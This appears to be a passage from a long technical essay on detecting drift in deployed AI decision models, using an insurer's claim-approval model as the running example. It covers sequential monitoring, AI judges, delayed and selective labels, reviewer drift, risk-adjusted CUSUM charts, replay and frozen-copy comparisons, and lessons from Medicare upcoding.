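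They then average the estimates since launch and apply the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas. The cap on false alarms still holds, however accurate the AI judge is. But the method may not detect drift sooner, because the combined estimate can range from −*η* to 1 + *η*, wider than an ordinary error rate, and the bound has to allow for that. Zhang and colleagues show that machine-made labels shorten the delay only if they reduce the noise enough to offset this wider range.

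The main experiments used one human label and 15 unlabeled cases at each time step, and usually allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The language-model experiment monitored Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model, as it answered questions from several standard tests, with harder questions introduced from step 200.

| Task | Average error rate passed the limit | Alarm with human labels only | Alarm with both kinds |
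|---|---|---|---|
| Images with gradually increasing noise | Step 600 | About step 800 | About step 760 |
| Questions for a language model | Step 280 | About step 530 | About step 500 |

On the images, a monitor that used no human labels never raised an alarm. On the questions, the alarm came earlier with a better AI judge. It came at step 509 on average with the weakest of five judges and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. False alarms on this task stayed below the target rate.

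The experiments support the guarantee, but the reduction in detection delay is modest. Compared with human labels alone, combining human labels with the judge's labels shortened the delay by 12 to 20% in the table, and by about a third with GPT-4.1 as the judge. An insurer that can afford only a few human reviews would still wait a long time to detect drift.

### Why the average hides a slow drift

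Both methods monitor the average error rate since launch, which is a serious weakness when drift is slow. If the error rate rises steadily from launch, the average rises only about half as much. The average rises even less if the model worked normally for a long time before drifting.

| Situation | Current error rate | Average since launch | Average of last 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 30 of a drift that began at launch | 8.0% | 6.6% | 7.4% |
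| Week 50 of a drift that began at launch | 10.0% | 7.6% | 9.4% |
| Week 50 of a drift that began after two normal years | 10.0% | 5.8% | 9.4% |

If the drift began at launch, the current error rate reaches the insurer's alarm level of 9.5% in week 45. The average error rate since launch doesn't reach it until week 89, when the current rate is 13.9%. By then the model has wrongly approved about 4,000 extra claims, compared with about 1,000 by week 45. An insurer relying on this average would face the same delay even if it reviewed every decision.

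Zhang and colleagues justify the average by saying they want to detect persistent deterioration, not momentary lapses. That is reasonable if an alarm means taking the model out of service, but the delay is too long for an insurer that only wants to know when to investigate.

One remedy is to use only recent reviews. Once this drift has lasted 13 weeks, a 13-week average is never more than 0.6 points behind it, but the average is noisier. At 50 reviews a week, it covers 650 reviews and has a standard error of about 0.85 points. If the insurer checked each new quarter against a limit of two standard errors, it would have about a 9% chance of a false alarm in the first year and 37% within five years. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) gives a bound on a recent window's error rate that stays valid over repeated checks, if the reviewed cases are a random sample of that window. Such a bound has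 to be wider, so it takes longer to detect drift.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, bet directly on the current error rate. Each review multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1 + *λ*(*z* − *ε*), where *λ* is the stake, *z* is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, and *ε* is the highest acceptable error rate. The bettor stakes nothing while past errors average less than *ε*, so a long good record can delay the first bets after a change. Using only recent cases to set the stake shortens the delay. But Timans and colleagues warn that a short window makes the monitor more sensitive to misleading runs of cases, which raises the chance of a false alarm.

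They tested this on a system for spotting unfamiliar images, increasing the share of such images by 5 percentage points every 200 steps. A plain average of the errors raised too many false alarms because it made no allowance for random variation. The betting monitor stayed within its limit on false alarms but took longer to react.

The insurer can also restart the test continually. In *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation*, Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) start a new confidence sequence with every observation. A confidence sequence is a range, updated as data arrive, that has a high chance of containing the true rate at all times. If the rate hasn't changed, all the ranges should overlap. The method raises an alarm when no single rate fits all of them, so good results from the years before a drift no longer mask it.

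Restarting weakens the protection against false alarms. If each sequence has a 5% chance of ever being wrong, the guaranteed average run before a false alarm is only 1/0.05 = 20 reviews. To average no more than one false alarm in ten years at 50 reviews a week, that chance has to be 1 in 26,000. In betting terms, the wealth needed for an alarm rises from 20 times the stake to 26,000 times, which takes about 3.4 times as much evidence. An insurer that also wanted to cap the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 5% would have to be stricter with every new sequence. For a sequence started after two years, the wealth would have to reach about 890 million times the stake.

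*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) instead monitors calibration, which is how well the probabilities a model gives match how often the predicted events happen. The method compares each result with all earlier ones, so it needs no separate baseline period. But results from after a change gradually join the comparison set, and the evidence of the change fades. Slow drift could therefore go undetected, much as it does with a moving baseline.

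### Choosing which decisions to review

When a provider releases a new version of a model, most reviews may be unnecessary. In *Pay Only for Disagreement*, Balachandran (2026) notes that if the old and new versions make the same decision on a claim, both are right or both are wrong, so only disagreements can change the error rate. If the versions disagree on 2% of claims, the insurer knows without any review that the error rate has risen by at most 2 percentage points.

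If the old and new versions disagree more often, experts need to review only a sample of the disagreements. In Balachandran's tests, 56% of harmless updates needed no labels. Updates that did need labels required a median of 327, compared with 2,906 when reviewers sampled all cases. An insurer can take the old version's decisions from its own records.

If the insurer accepts any update that raises the error rate by less than 1 point, ten updates could raise it by almost 10 points. The insurer should therefore also compare each new version with the original.

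Between updates, the insurer can save money by reviewing few claims while all seems well and more when something looks suspicious. Cao studied what should trigger the extra reviews. A rule based only on past labels cannot react until the next label arrives, which can take 99 cases when one case in 100 is labeled. Changes in the incoming cases can trigger reviews sooner. In a simulation where the error rate rose from 7% to 14% and the cases also changed, this trigger led to an alarm after about 1,300 cases, however small the normal review budget was. The fastest of 12 rules based only on labels took between 4,692 and 20,601 cases, depending on the budget.

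The trigger works badly when only the model changes, the situation that most concerns the insurer. Cao simulated this by raising the errors of a travel-time model without altering the cases. At the smallest budget, none of the 500 runs raised an alarm within 200,000 cases. Adding a second trigger based on past labels reduced the failures to 49. Harmless changes in the cases also caused problems. In Washington, where the income model had become more accurate, the trigger selected more than 99% of cases for labeling. An insurer that uses such a trigger should therefore also label a steady random sample of cases.

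### Late outcomes

Some errors come to light only months later, through appeals, investigations or a patient's recovery. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested how label delays affect monitoring of a mental-health model whose precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. With immediate labels, a monitor detected the fall soon after it began. With labels a week late, it raised the alarm several steps later, and with labels a month late it never did. The simulation covered only about 33 days, so the last result shows little more than that a monitor can't detect a fall before the labels arrive.

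An insurer can estimate accuracy without labels, but the estimates are least reliable when it needs them most. A common method assumes that the model's confidence scores are still accurate. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that when the relationship between cases and correct answers changes, such estimates typically overstate performance. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites earlier work that found that without labels, a monitor can detect only changes in the cases.

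In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) proves that old labels alone can't guarantee anything about current errors. Any record of past results is compatible both with all of today's automated decisions being right and with all of them being wrong. An organization must therefore assume a limit on how fast the error rate can rise. Deng multiplies that limit by the average age of the labels and adds the result to the estimated error rate.

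This creates a trade-off between having enough labels and having fresh ones. Suppose the insurer reviews 50 claims a week, results take eight weeks, and the error rate can rise by at most 0.1 points a week. Adding two standard errors for chance to the allowance for age gives these margins:

| Labels used | Margin for chance | Allowance for age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 3.1 points | 1.0 point | 4.1 points |
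| 16 weeks | 1.5 points | 1.6 points | 3.1 points |
| 52 weeks | 0.9 points | 3.4 points | 4.3 points |

About 16 weeks is best here. If drift could be faster, the insurer would need a shorter window or more reviews.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Often the model's own decision determines whether anyone learns the right answer. A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. An insurer's natural source of labels is appeals, but patients appeal only refusals, and only some of them. If patients appeal 35 of 700 refusals and win 20, the insurer learns little about the other 665 refusals and nothing about the approvals, which is where the errors from a drift toward approval occur.

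Deng proposes sending a random share of automated decisions to human analysts, with a known probability that doesn't depend on the expected answer. In simulated audits of three sets of financial transactions, the model could safely automate 67 to 84% of decisions if risks were assumed not to change over time. People still had to review 24 to 46% of all transactions, including the audits. Too few audits delayed automation, and too many eventually used up the time automation was meant to save.

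Random review works well when an expert can judge a case from the file, but it doesn't reveal whether a refused borrower would have repaid. To find out, the bank would have to approve a random sample of the applications it would normally refuse and accept the losses.

Treatment can also change the outcome that a model predicted. Suppose a hospital's model warns that a patient will deteriorate, and doctors prevent it. The record then shows a false warning, so the model looks less accurate when doctors respond well. Timans and colleagues cite van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025), who argue that a shift in the data can be a sign that a model is working as intended. A hospital can reduce the problem by asking experts whether each warning was justified by what was known at the time. An insurer should do the same, because a patient's good recovery doesn't prove that the operation was necessary.

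### When the reviewers change

An audit treats the reviewer's verdict as the truth, but reviewers' standards can drift too. New staff may be stricter, and experienced staff may get used to the model's decisions and stop questioning them.

Suppose reviewers catch 80% of wrong decisions and mistakenly reject 3% of correct ones. If the true error rate is 5%, the measured error rate will be 0.80 × 5% + 0.03 × 95%, or about 6.9%. If the true rate rises to 7.5% while the reviewers become more lenient and reject only 1% of correct decisions, the measured rate will still be about 6.9%, even though the model is making 50% more errors.

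The insurer can check for this by mixing old claims whose answers are well established into the reviewers' ordinary work, without telling them which they are. Hiding the model's decision until the reviewer has reached a verdict would reduce the temptation to agree with it. Having a second reviewer judge the same claims can show how often experts disagree, but it won't reveal a drift that affects everyone.

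AI judges need the same checks, especially if the insurer rents them from a provider that can change them without notice. Zhang and colleagues' method handles such changes well because it compares the AI judge with human reviewers in every period. If the judge becomes more lenient, both of its error rates fall, but the estimate remains unbiased. The method does not protect against a change in the human reviewers.

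### Monitoring duties in law

As Balachandran explains, Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release in proportion to the risk, and Article 12 requires logs that make changes traceable. Facchini adds that a company offering a high-risk system built on someone else's general-purpose model must monitor that system for as long as it is in use. This is difficult if the model's provider can replace it, because the old audit would then describe a model that is no longer running. Facchini suggests testing whether a property persists across a provider's successive models, as the advantage for founders from elite universities did.

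In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration has long required manufacturers of medical devices, which include some diagnostic AI, to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. These reports depend on someone noticing the harm. A device that gradually began to diagnose a condition too often might lead to very few reports, so its manufacturer would still need to review a random sample of its results.

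## Has the model changed, or have the cases?

If an insurer's approval rate rises from 30% to 35%, the model may have become more lenient, or the claims may have become stronger. The insurer would want to correct a lenient model, but it should pay stronger claims.

The favorable rate, *r*, depends on three quantities. The base rate, *b*, is the share of claims that truly deserve approval. The model approves a share *s* of the deserving claims and a share *f* of the undeserving ones. Then

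*r* = *b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*

| | Base rate (*b*) | Deserving claims approved (*s*) | Undeserving claims approved (*f*) | Approval rate (*r*) | Approvals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 25% | 90% | 10% | 30% | 75% |
| Stronger claims | 31.25% | 90% | 10% | 35% | 80% |
| More lenient model | 25% | 90% | 16.7% | 35% | 64% |

No amount of data on the approval rate can distinguish the last two rows. Each claim has a 35% chance of approval in both, so any given record of approvals and refusals is equally likely under either. The shape of the rise doesn't help either, because a slow increase in *b* can produce the same weekly rates as a slow increase in *f*.

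Hospitals faced this problem in spring 2020. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) studied a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Between three weeks before and three weeks after the first COVID-19 case, the share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The hospitals had canceled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But the 35% drop in patients cannot explain the whole rise, because even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the share would have reached only about 14%. The number of alerts also grew, from 953 to 1,363 a day.

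The extra alerts could have been correct warnings about very ill people, or mistakes by a model trained without any COVID-19 cases. Wong and colleagues did not check the alerts' accuracy, so we can't tell which from their counts. The University of Michigan paused its alerts after nurses complained that there were too many.

### What an audit can settle

The two explanations predict different shares of correct approvals, so an outcome audit can distinguish them. Suppose experts review a random sample of 80 approvals from week 50. If they find at least 59 correct, stronger claims are the better explanation; otherwise, a more lenient model is. This rule has about a 5% chance of picking the wrong explanation, whichever one is true.

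Eighty reviews are enough only because the choice is between two exact alternatives. If both causes contributed, the insurer would need about 775 reviews to estimate each one's share of the rise to within 20 percentage points. The insurer may also have to establish what share of approvals was correct at launch, which means reviewing cases from both periods. Detecting a fall from 75% to 64% takes about 285 reviews from each period, and detecting a rise from 75% to 80% takes about 940, by the sample-size formula for audits.

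The share of approvals that are correct can also mislead, because it depends on the base rate. If *b* fell to 20% and the model stayed the same, only 69% of approvals would be correct. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) recommends tracking recall (*s*) and specificity (1 − *f*), because neither depends on the base rate. Prati and de Faria tested a detector that keeps a separate running estimate for each class of case, using artificial data and four real datasets. It raised no extra false alarms when only the base rate changed, unlike detectors based on the overall error rate.

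To measure *s* and *f*, the insurer has to audit refusals as well as approvals. Suppose it estimates from the audits that 225 of week 50's 350 approvals were correct and 25 of its 650 refusals were wrong. Then 250 of the 1,000 claims deserved approval, so *b* is 25%, *s* is 225/250 = 90% and *f* is 125/750 = 16.7%. If the insurer audits 200 approvals and 200 refusals, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points for *b* and 1.3 for *f*. That is precise enough to distinguish the two explanations, which differ by more than 6 points on both *b* and *f*.

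Prati and de Faria also show how to divide a change in a performance measure between the two causes, and their method works for the approval rate too. It multiplies the change in each quantity by the average of the others before and after:

change in *r* = (average *s* − average *f*) × change in *b* + average *b* × change in *s* + (1 − average *b*) × change in *f*

If *b* has risen to 28% and *f* to 13.6%, the higher base rate accounts for 2.3 points of the 5-point rise, and the more frequent approval of undeserving claims accounts for the other 2.7.

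A rise in *f* can occur even if the model hasn't changed, because *f* is an average over different kinds of undeserving claims. Suppose the model approves 5% of claims with obvious faults and 30% of well-documented claims for unnecessary treatment. If the well-documented claims make up 20% of undeserving claims, *f* is 10%. If their share grows to 47%, *f* rises to 16.7% with no change in the model. An audit can show that errors have become more common, but the insurer needs another test to find out whether the model is responsible.

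### Estimating the base rate without new reviews

An insurer that believes *s* and *f* have stayed the same can solve the formula for the base rate:

*b* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction from 1978, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. With *r* at 35%, it gives an estimated base rate of (0.35 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 31.25%. But it gives the same estimate if the true base rate is still 25% and the model has become more lenient. The correction can measure a change in the cases only if the insurer knows that the model's error rates have not changed.

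*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) extends this approach to any number of classes. One example is a pneumonia model that normally finds the disease in 0.1% of patients, then finds it in 5% in January. Lipton, Wang and Smola write that estimating the true rate is "impossible" without assumptions about what changed. They assume label shift, meaning that the share of patients with pneumonia has changed, but within each group, those with pneumonia and those without, X-rays look the same as before. A fixed model then keeps the same error rates, so its new outputs reveal the new base rate. This works even if the model is inaccurate, as long as its outputs differ enough between classes to carry information about that rate.

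The assumption is reasonable for a disease outbreak that produces familiar symptoms. It is weaker for insurance claims, because clinics can learn to write more persuasive requests for the same patients.

An unchanged AI judge can have very different error rates on different cases. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large graded two other models' answers to biology questions. Fiedler measured its quality as a judge by *s* − *f*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. It was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. In the worst case, using one set of error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

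Fiedler also shows that errors in the assumed rates distort the estimate more when *s* − *f* is small, because the correction divides by that difference. Suppose the true base rate is 25% and the insurer's figure for *f* is 2 points too low. The estimated base rate is 1.9 points too high if *s* is 90% and the assumed *f* is 10%, but 7.5 points too high if *s* is 60% and the assumed *f* is 40%.

Researchers nevertheless use the correction on a large scale. For example, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured GPT-5.4's error rates on 164 pairs of items from scientific reviews, then used them to correct the model's counts across 65,704 pairs. The paper acknowledges that this assumes constant error rates across all the pairs.

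### Testing whether the cases look different

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, check part of the label-shift assumption instead of taking it for granted. Their method distinguishes a change in how common a disease is from a change in the images, such as a new scanner or a different mix of patients:

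1. It compares the model's output scores in an old and a new set of images, and separately compares embeddings from another network that learned from images without labels.
2. If either comparison finds a difference, it estimates the new disease rate from the model's scores.
3. It resamples the old images to match that rate.
4. It compares the embeddings again. If the difference has disappeared, the method attributes the shift to the disease rate. If a difference remains, the images themselves have changed.
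5. In that case, it compares the scores again to judge whether the disease rate changed too.

The researchers tested the method on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. It correctly identified a changed disease rate 85% of the time on average with 500 new images, and 95% with 1,000. When both the disease rate and the images had changed, it was right 85% of the time with 1,000 images.

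These are good results for a method that needs no new labels, but the method assumes that the model is fixed. It can only detect a change in the disease rate, the images, or both. If a provider replaced the model and its scores rose, the method would still attribute the rise to the patients or the images. An insurer could use the same comparisons to look for a changed model, since a rise in approvals with no detected change in the embeddings would be suspicious. This would be weak evidence, however, because the embedding tests detected fewer than half of the changes in disease rate.

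### Adjusting for recorded features

Most insurers know the patient's age, the diagnosis and the treatment requested for each claim, so they can estimate how often the model would have approved such claims at launch. If the approval rate has risen only because more claims are of kinds the model always approved, that estimated rate will rise too.

In *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000) built this adjustment into the CUSUM, the running total of evidence for a change. They wanted to monitor surgeons' death rates without penalizing those who operate on the sickest patients. High complication rates had recently gone unnoticed for too long in several well-publicized cases, and the paper cites a review of heart surgery in Bristol, England.

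The risk-adjusted CUSUM gives each patient an expected probability of death, *p*, based on their condition before surgery. It then tests whether the odds of death have multiplied by a chosen factor, *R*. The scores are

- ln(*R* / (1 − *p* + *Rp*)) if the patient dies
- ln(1 / (1 − *p* + *Rp*)) if the patient survives

The death of a low-risk patient therefore adds more to the total than the death of a high-risk one. With *R* = 2, the death of a patient with a 2.5% risk scores +0.67, and survival −0.02. In a much riskier group, a death scores +0.26, and survival −0.43.

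Steiner and colleagues applied the chart to 6,994 heart operations at one British center between 1992 and 1998. They used the first two years to estimate the risks, which ranged from 2.5% to 86%, and ran the chart on the next five. They set the threshold to give one false alarm every 9,600 patients, or about nine years. At that setting, the chart would take an average of 215 patients to detect a doubling of the odds of death, compared with 485 for a CUSUM that added up actual minus expected deaths.

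An ordinary CUSUM raised alarms for unusually good results among trainee surgeons in March 1995 and unusually bad results from one experienced surgeon in late 1994. Both alarms disappeared after risk adjustment. The trainees had been given easier cases, and a senior surgeon took over when an operation ran into serious trouble. The result for the experienced surgeon is less certain, because small errors in the estimated risks could have pushed the adjusted chart briefly over the threshold.

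For an insurer, *p* is the chance that the model would have approved a similar claim at launch. A rise from 30% to 35% multiplies the odds of approval by about 1.25, so 1.25 is a sensible value for *R*. Approving a claim with a *p* of 10% then adds 0.20 to the total, while approving one with a *p* of 80% adds only 0.04. If stronger claims arrive and the model treats them as it did at launch, the total still tends to fall.

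### What the adjustment leaves out

An adjustment can correct only for recorded features. The case of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients, shows this limit. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) reports that a version of the risk-adjusted CUSUM could in theory have detected the excess deaths by the end of 1985, 13 years before his arrest. But nobody had the necessary data on each doctor's patients.

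Researchers later ran such a chart on 1,009 family doctors, using data from 1993 to 1999. The records contained little about patients' health, and death rates varied more than 30-fold between doctors even after adjustment for age. The researchers widened the expected range of variation to allow for the missing information, but 12 doctors still crossed the threshold, including Shipman. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates.

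Spiegelhalter and Best conclude that such charts are useful for screening, as long as a careful investigation follows each alarm. By contrast, *Routine mortality monitoring for detecting mass murder in UK general practice* (2008) describes monitoring as a backstop at best. Doctors' practices changed too often for monitoring beyond three years, and over that period the charts consistently had a better than even chance of detecting a murderer only when there were 10 excess deaths a year. More than 15% of the alarms were false.

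An insurer can test its model directly by having it decide last year's claims again, which isn't possible with a surgeon's past operations.

### Holding the cases or the model fixed

Replay resubmits old claims as fixed probes, which removes any effect of stronger new claims. In general, according to *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026), a shift must come from the base rate if the cases within each class look the same as before, and from the relationship between inputs and labels if the inputs are fixed. In a replay, the inputs are the claims and the labels are the model's decisions.

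Replay, like any fixed probe, tests only the cases it includes, so it would miss a new version that is too generous with a treatment that did not exist last spring.

A frozen copy covers new kinds of claims. The insurer keeps the launch version running and gives it every new claim, but acts only on the current model's decisions. The rise in the approval rate then splits exactly into two parts:

rise = (current model − frozen copy, on today's claims) + (frozen copy on today's claims − frozen copy on launch claims)

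If the current model approves 350 of this week's 1,000 claims and the frozen copy approves 320, the change in the model accounts for 3 points of the rise and the change in the claims accounts for the other 2. As with replay, running both versions on the same claims keeps the noise low.

The difficulty is keeping the copy frozen. An insurer that runs a model on its own computers can save the weights, prompts and settings, but it must then decide every claim twice. If it rents the model, the provider may withdraw old versions, and Facchini's test suggests that even a dated version can change. Risk adjustment is a rough substitute for the copy, because it estimates *p* with a simple statistical imitation of the launch model.

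A comparison group can help when neither test is possible. Suppose approvals rise by 5 points in a region that uses the model and by 3 points in a region where people make the decisions. If the claims changed in the same way in both regions and the human reviewers' standards stayed the same, the model accounts for 2 of the 5 points. Those are large assumptions, because a bad winter or a new clinic may affect only one region, and reviewers' standards may drift too. Randomly assigning claims to the model or to reviewers makes the two groups of claims comparable, but it doesn't keep the reviewers' standards from drifting.

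The Shipman case provides some evidence that comparison groups can be accurate. In 2001 Richard Baker compared the number of death certificates Shipman signed with the number expected based on other local doctors. Spiegelhalter and Best report that Baker estimated 224 excess deaths among patients aged 65 or over, almost exactly the number of victims of that age whom a public inquiry confirmed a year later.

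### When the rise is correct

The baseline describes what the model used to do, which may not be what it should have done. Someone who defends a rising approval rate can reasonably argue that the old model was too strict.

Suppose that at launch 40% of claims deserved approval, and the model approved 70% of those and 3.3% of the rest, for an overall approval rate of 30%. An update then raises the share of deserving claims it approves to 82.5%, which brings the overall rate to 35%. Auditors would see the improvement mainly in the refusals, where the share that were wrong fell from 17% to 11%. The share of approvals that were correct rose only from 93% to 94%. If the insurer restored the old version to bring the approval rate back down, it would wrongly refuse another 50 claims a week.

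However, approving a larger share of deserving claims cannot explain every rise in the approval rate. In the example at the start of this section, the model already approved 90% of deserving claims. Approving all of them would raise the overall approval rate only to 32.5%, so at least part of a rise to 35% must come from stronger claims or more wrongful approvals.

Replay and an audit together can distinguish four simple explanations.

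| Share of old claims approved now | Audit of recent decisions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | *s* and *f* unchanged | Claims are stronger |
| Unchanged | *f* has risen | Undeserving claims are harder to recognize |
| Higher | *f* has risen | The model is more lenient |
| Higher | *s* has risen | The old model was too strict |

The standard for a correct decision can also change, as in the earlier example of new medical guidelines. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 claims no longer deserve approval, but the model still approves 45 of them. The approval rate stays at 30%, but *b* has fallen from 25% to 20% and *f* has risen from 10% to 15%. Replay would not detect this change. The insurer needs reviewers to apply the new guidelines to current claims, and also to a sample of old claims before it compares error rates.

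### When the model writes the record

Adjusting for recorded features fails if the drifting system also writes those features. Steiner and colleagues noted the same problem in surgery, where the standard risk score left out some relevant factors, such as lung disease, because a surgeon could "unwittingly (or knowingly) load the prior risk" and always appear to do better than expected.

An AI tool that summarizes medical records before a decision can have the same effect. Suppose the insurer's model approves 50% of claims that the tool marks as complex and 20% of those it marks as routine. If a third of claims are marked complex, the approval rate is 30%. The tool then drifts and marks half of all claims as complex, although the patients are no sicker. The approval rate rises to 35%. The expected rate also rises to 35% because the adjustment relies on the tool's labels, so a risk-adjusted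 CUSUM would count the whole rise as a change in the cases.

Replay can fail in the same way. If the insurer resubmits old claims with the labels the tool gave them last year, the model will make the same decisions as before. The insurer has to rerun the whole system, including the tool, on the original medical records. A frozen copy must also include the old version of the tool.

The insurer can limit the adjustment to features that the tool cannot affect, such as age, laboratory results and earlier prescriptions. This makes the adjustment less complete, so more real changes in the patients will look like drift. Alternatively, experts can check a sample of the tool's labels against the original records, but only if the records are independent of the tool. If an AI scribe drafts the doctor's notes, the experts may be comparing two AI systems' accounts of the patient, and will need evidence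 that comes from neither, such as test results or a physical examination.

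## What Medicare billing records teach about rising favorable codes

Since 1983, Medicare has paid hospitals according to diagnosis codes that the hospitals assign themselves, and economists have been trying for almost as long to explain why higher-paying codes have become more common. Medicare pays a set price for each stay based on its diagnosis-related group, or DRG. The main diagnosis usually determines the base group. The hospital can then list up to 24 secondary diagnoses, and the most serious of them generally determines which of two or three severity levels applies. *Trend Toward More Expensive Inpatient Hospital Stays in Medicare Emerged Before COVID-19* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2021) gives pneumonia as an example. Medicare pays $4,175 for a stay without complications, $5,691 with a minor complication and $8,505 with a major one, such as acute respiratory failure. Adding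 one diagnosis can therefore double the payment, regardless of how long the patient stays.

In 1981 the physician Donald Simborg predicted that hospitals paid this way would shift toward better-paid codes, which he called "DRG creep". Codes can rise because patients are sicker, because hospitals record real conditions more completely, or because they inflate their bills. In the base-rate formula, these causes raise *b*, *s* and *f* respectively. Strictly, only the last is upcoding, but many economists use the word for any systematic move to higher codes, accurate or not. Levin, Crespin and colleagues note that researchers have no standard way to measure upcoding (*Methodologies to Measure Upcoding in Provider Settings*, 2024).

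### Coding the same charts again

In 1984 Medicare paid hospitals more per patient than it had projected. In *The Medicare Case Mix Index Increase*, Carter and Ginsburg (1985) tried to work out how much of the rise came from each of three factors: medical practice, patients' needs and coding. The case mix index is the average payment weight of hospital patients, so it goes up when more of them fall into expensive groups. Carter and Ginsburg later estimated that coding changes had raised the index by 2.8% through fiscal 1984.

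Bills alone cannot show whether a code fits the patient, so for *How Much Change in the Case Mix Index*, Carter, Newhouse and Relles (1990) had a national sample of 7,887 medical charts recoded. Suppose the hospitals' own codes show a 3% rise in the index between two years, while independent coders who apply one standard to both years find a 2% rise. Then 2 percentage points of the rise come from changes in the patients, and the remaining point comes from changes in how hospitals code.

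About two-thirds of the rise between 1986 and 1987 was real. Most of the rest came from generally more complete coding, and some from changes to the software that assigns the groups. Most of the extra $1 billion that Medicare paid therefore seemed justified. *Has DRG Creep Crept Up?* (1991), by the same researchers, found that only half of the next year's 3.3% rise was real. That rise cost Medicare $1.5 billion. An insurer that explains one year's rise in approvals can't assume the same explanation holds for the next.

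Independent coders' review of patient charts is the most direct evidence in the hospital literature, but it depends on what doctors write in those charts. If a hospital persuades its doctors to write down more complications, the independent coders will find them and count them as real.

Hsia and colleagues (1988) found coding errors in 21% of the hospital records they reviewed, and 62% of those errors favored the hospital. Carelessness alone might produce a more even split. But the other 38% did not favor the hospital, so an auditor who looked only for overcharges would have exaggerated the net effect.

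### Comparing hospitals with different incentives

If an aging population explains a rise in favorable codes, the rise should be similar at hospitals with different types of owners. In *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?*, Silverman and Skinner looked at pneumonia and other respiratory infections, for which Medicare paid about $2,000 more when a case was coded in the most expensive group. Between 1989 and 1996, that group's share of these cases rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that stayed not-for-profit, 23 points at those that stayed for-profit, and 37 points at those that converted to for-profit.

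Those gaps could reflect real illness only if sicker patients had concentrated in for-profit hospitals, which is possible but hard to believe on this scale. The comparison is less helpful for explaining the 10-point rise at the not-for-profits, which could be real or could be inflation that all hospitals shared. Some evidence points to shared inflation, because not-for-profits in heavily for-profit markets were almost as likely to upcode as their competitors.

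Dafny (2005), in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, used a price change instead. Before 1988, being 70 or older was enough to put a patient in many of the better-paid groups. Medicare then dropped the age rule and reset its prices, which sharply changed the payment for 43% of admissions. Price changes don't cause complications in patients, so a rise in recorded complications that is concentrated where the extra payment for them grew most points to coding.

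Dafny found that hospitals, especially for-profit ones, responded to changes in Medicare payments by moving patients into better-paying diagnosis codes. According to NBER's summary of the research, *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements*, Dafny found little sign that hospitals admitted more patients with the profitable diagnoses or improved those patients' care to attract more of them.

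The price design distinguishes changes in coding from changes in patients, but it can't show whether the new codes are accurate or inflated. A hospital that is paid more for recording complications has a reason to look for real ones it used to leave out. The design also measures only the response to a price change, so it misses any inflation that was already there.

Incentives can also affect coding by changing who manages hospitals. Dafny and Dranove (2006), in *Regulatory Exploitation and the Market for Corporate Control*, calculated that a hospital could add five or more percentage points to its operating margin by exploiting the 1988 change. Hospitals with more room to upcode were more likely to replace their management with a for-profit team. Favorable codes can therefore become more common across an industry even if no individual manager changes how they code.

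### Scoring the same bills with two formulas

In fiscal 2008 Medicare began replacing its diagnosis groups with the current ones, which give more weight to severity. It expected hospitals to record more complications in response, and wanted to remove the effect from future payments. It could not attribute the whole rise in the case mix index to this effect, because patients might also have become sicker.

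Medicare's payment rule for fiscal 2010 explains the solution. Analysts ran the 2008 bills through both the new grouping software and the old. The new software gave an index 2.8% higher. Since the patients were the same in both calculations, illness that both versions recognize cancels out. Part of the gap could still come from the new software itself, so the analysts did the same with 2007 bills, which hospitals had coded before the new groups took effect. There the gap was 0.3%. The estimated effect of changed coding was therefore

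1.028 / 1.003 = 1.025, or 2.5%

Cook and Averett later estimated that the new groups raised payment weights by 3%, according to Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues. That is close to the earlier figure, although the two estimates come from different methods.

The new groups were meant to recognize severity that the old ones missed. If patients developed more of those complications in 2008, the calculation would wrongly count them as a change in coding. It also does not measure whether the additional codes were accurate.

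### Sicker patients who leave sooner

The inspector general's report covers a later rise, between fiscal 2014 and 2019. The number of Medicare stays at the highest severity level grew by 19%, while total stays fell by 5%. By 2019, the highest level accounted for 3.5 million of 8.7 million stays, or 40%, and almost half of Medicare's $109.8 billion in hospital spending. From these figures, its share of stays in 2014 works out to about 32%.

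The report's main argument rests on the length of stays, because sicker patients usually stay longer.

| Severity level | Average stay in 2014 | Average stay in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| High | 6.9 days | 6.4 days |
| Medium | 4.7 days | 4.3 days |
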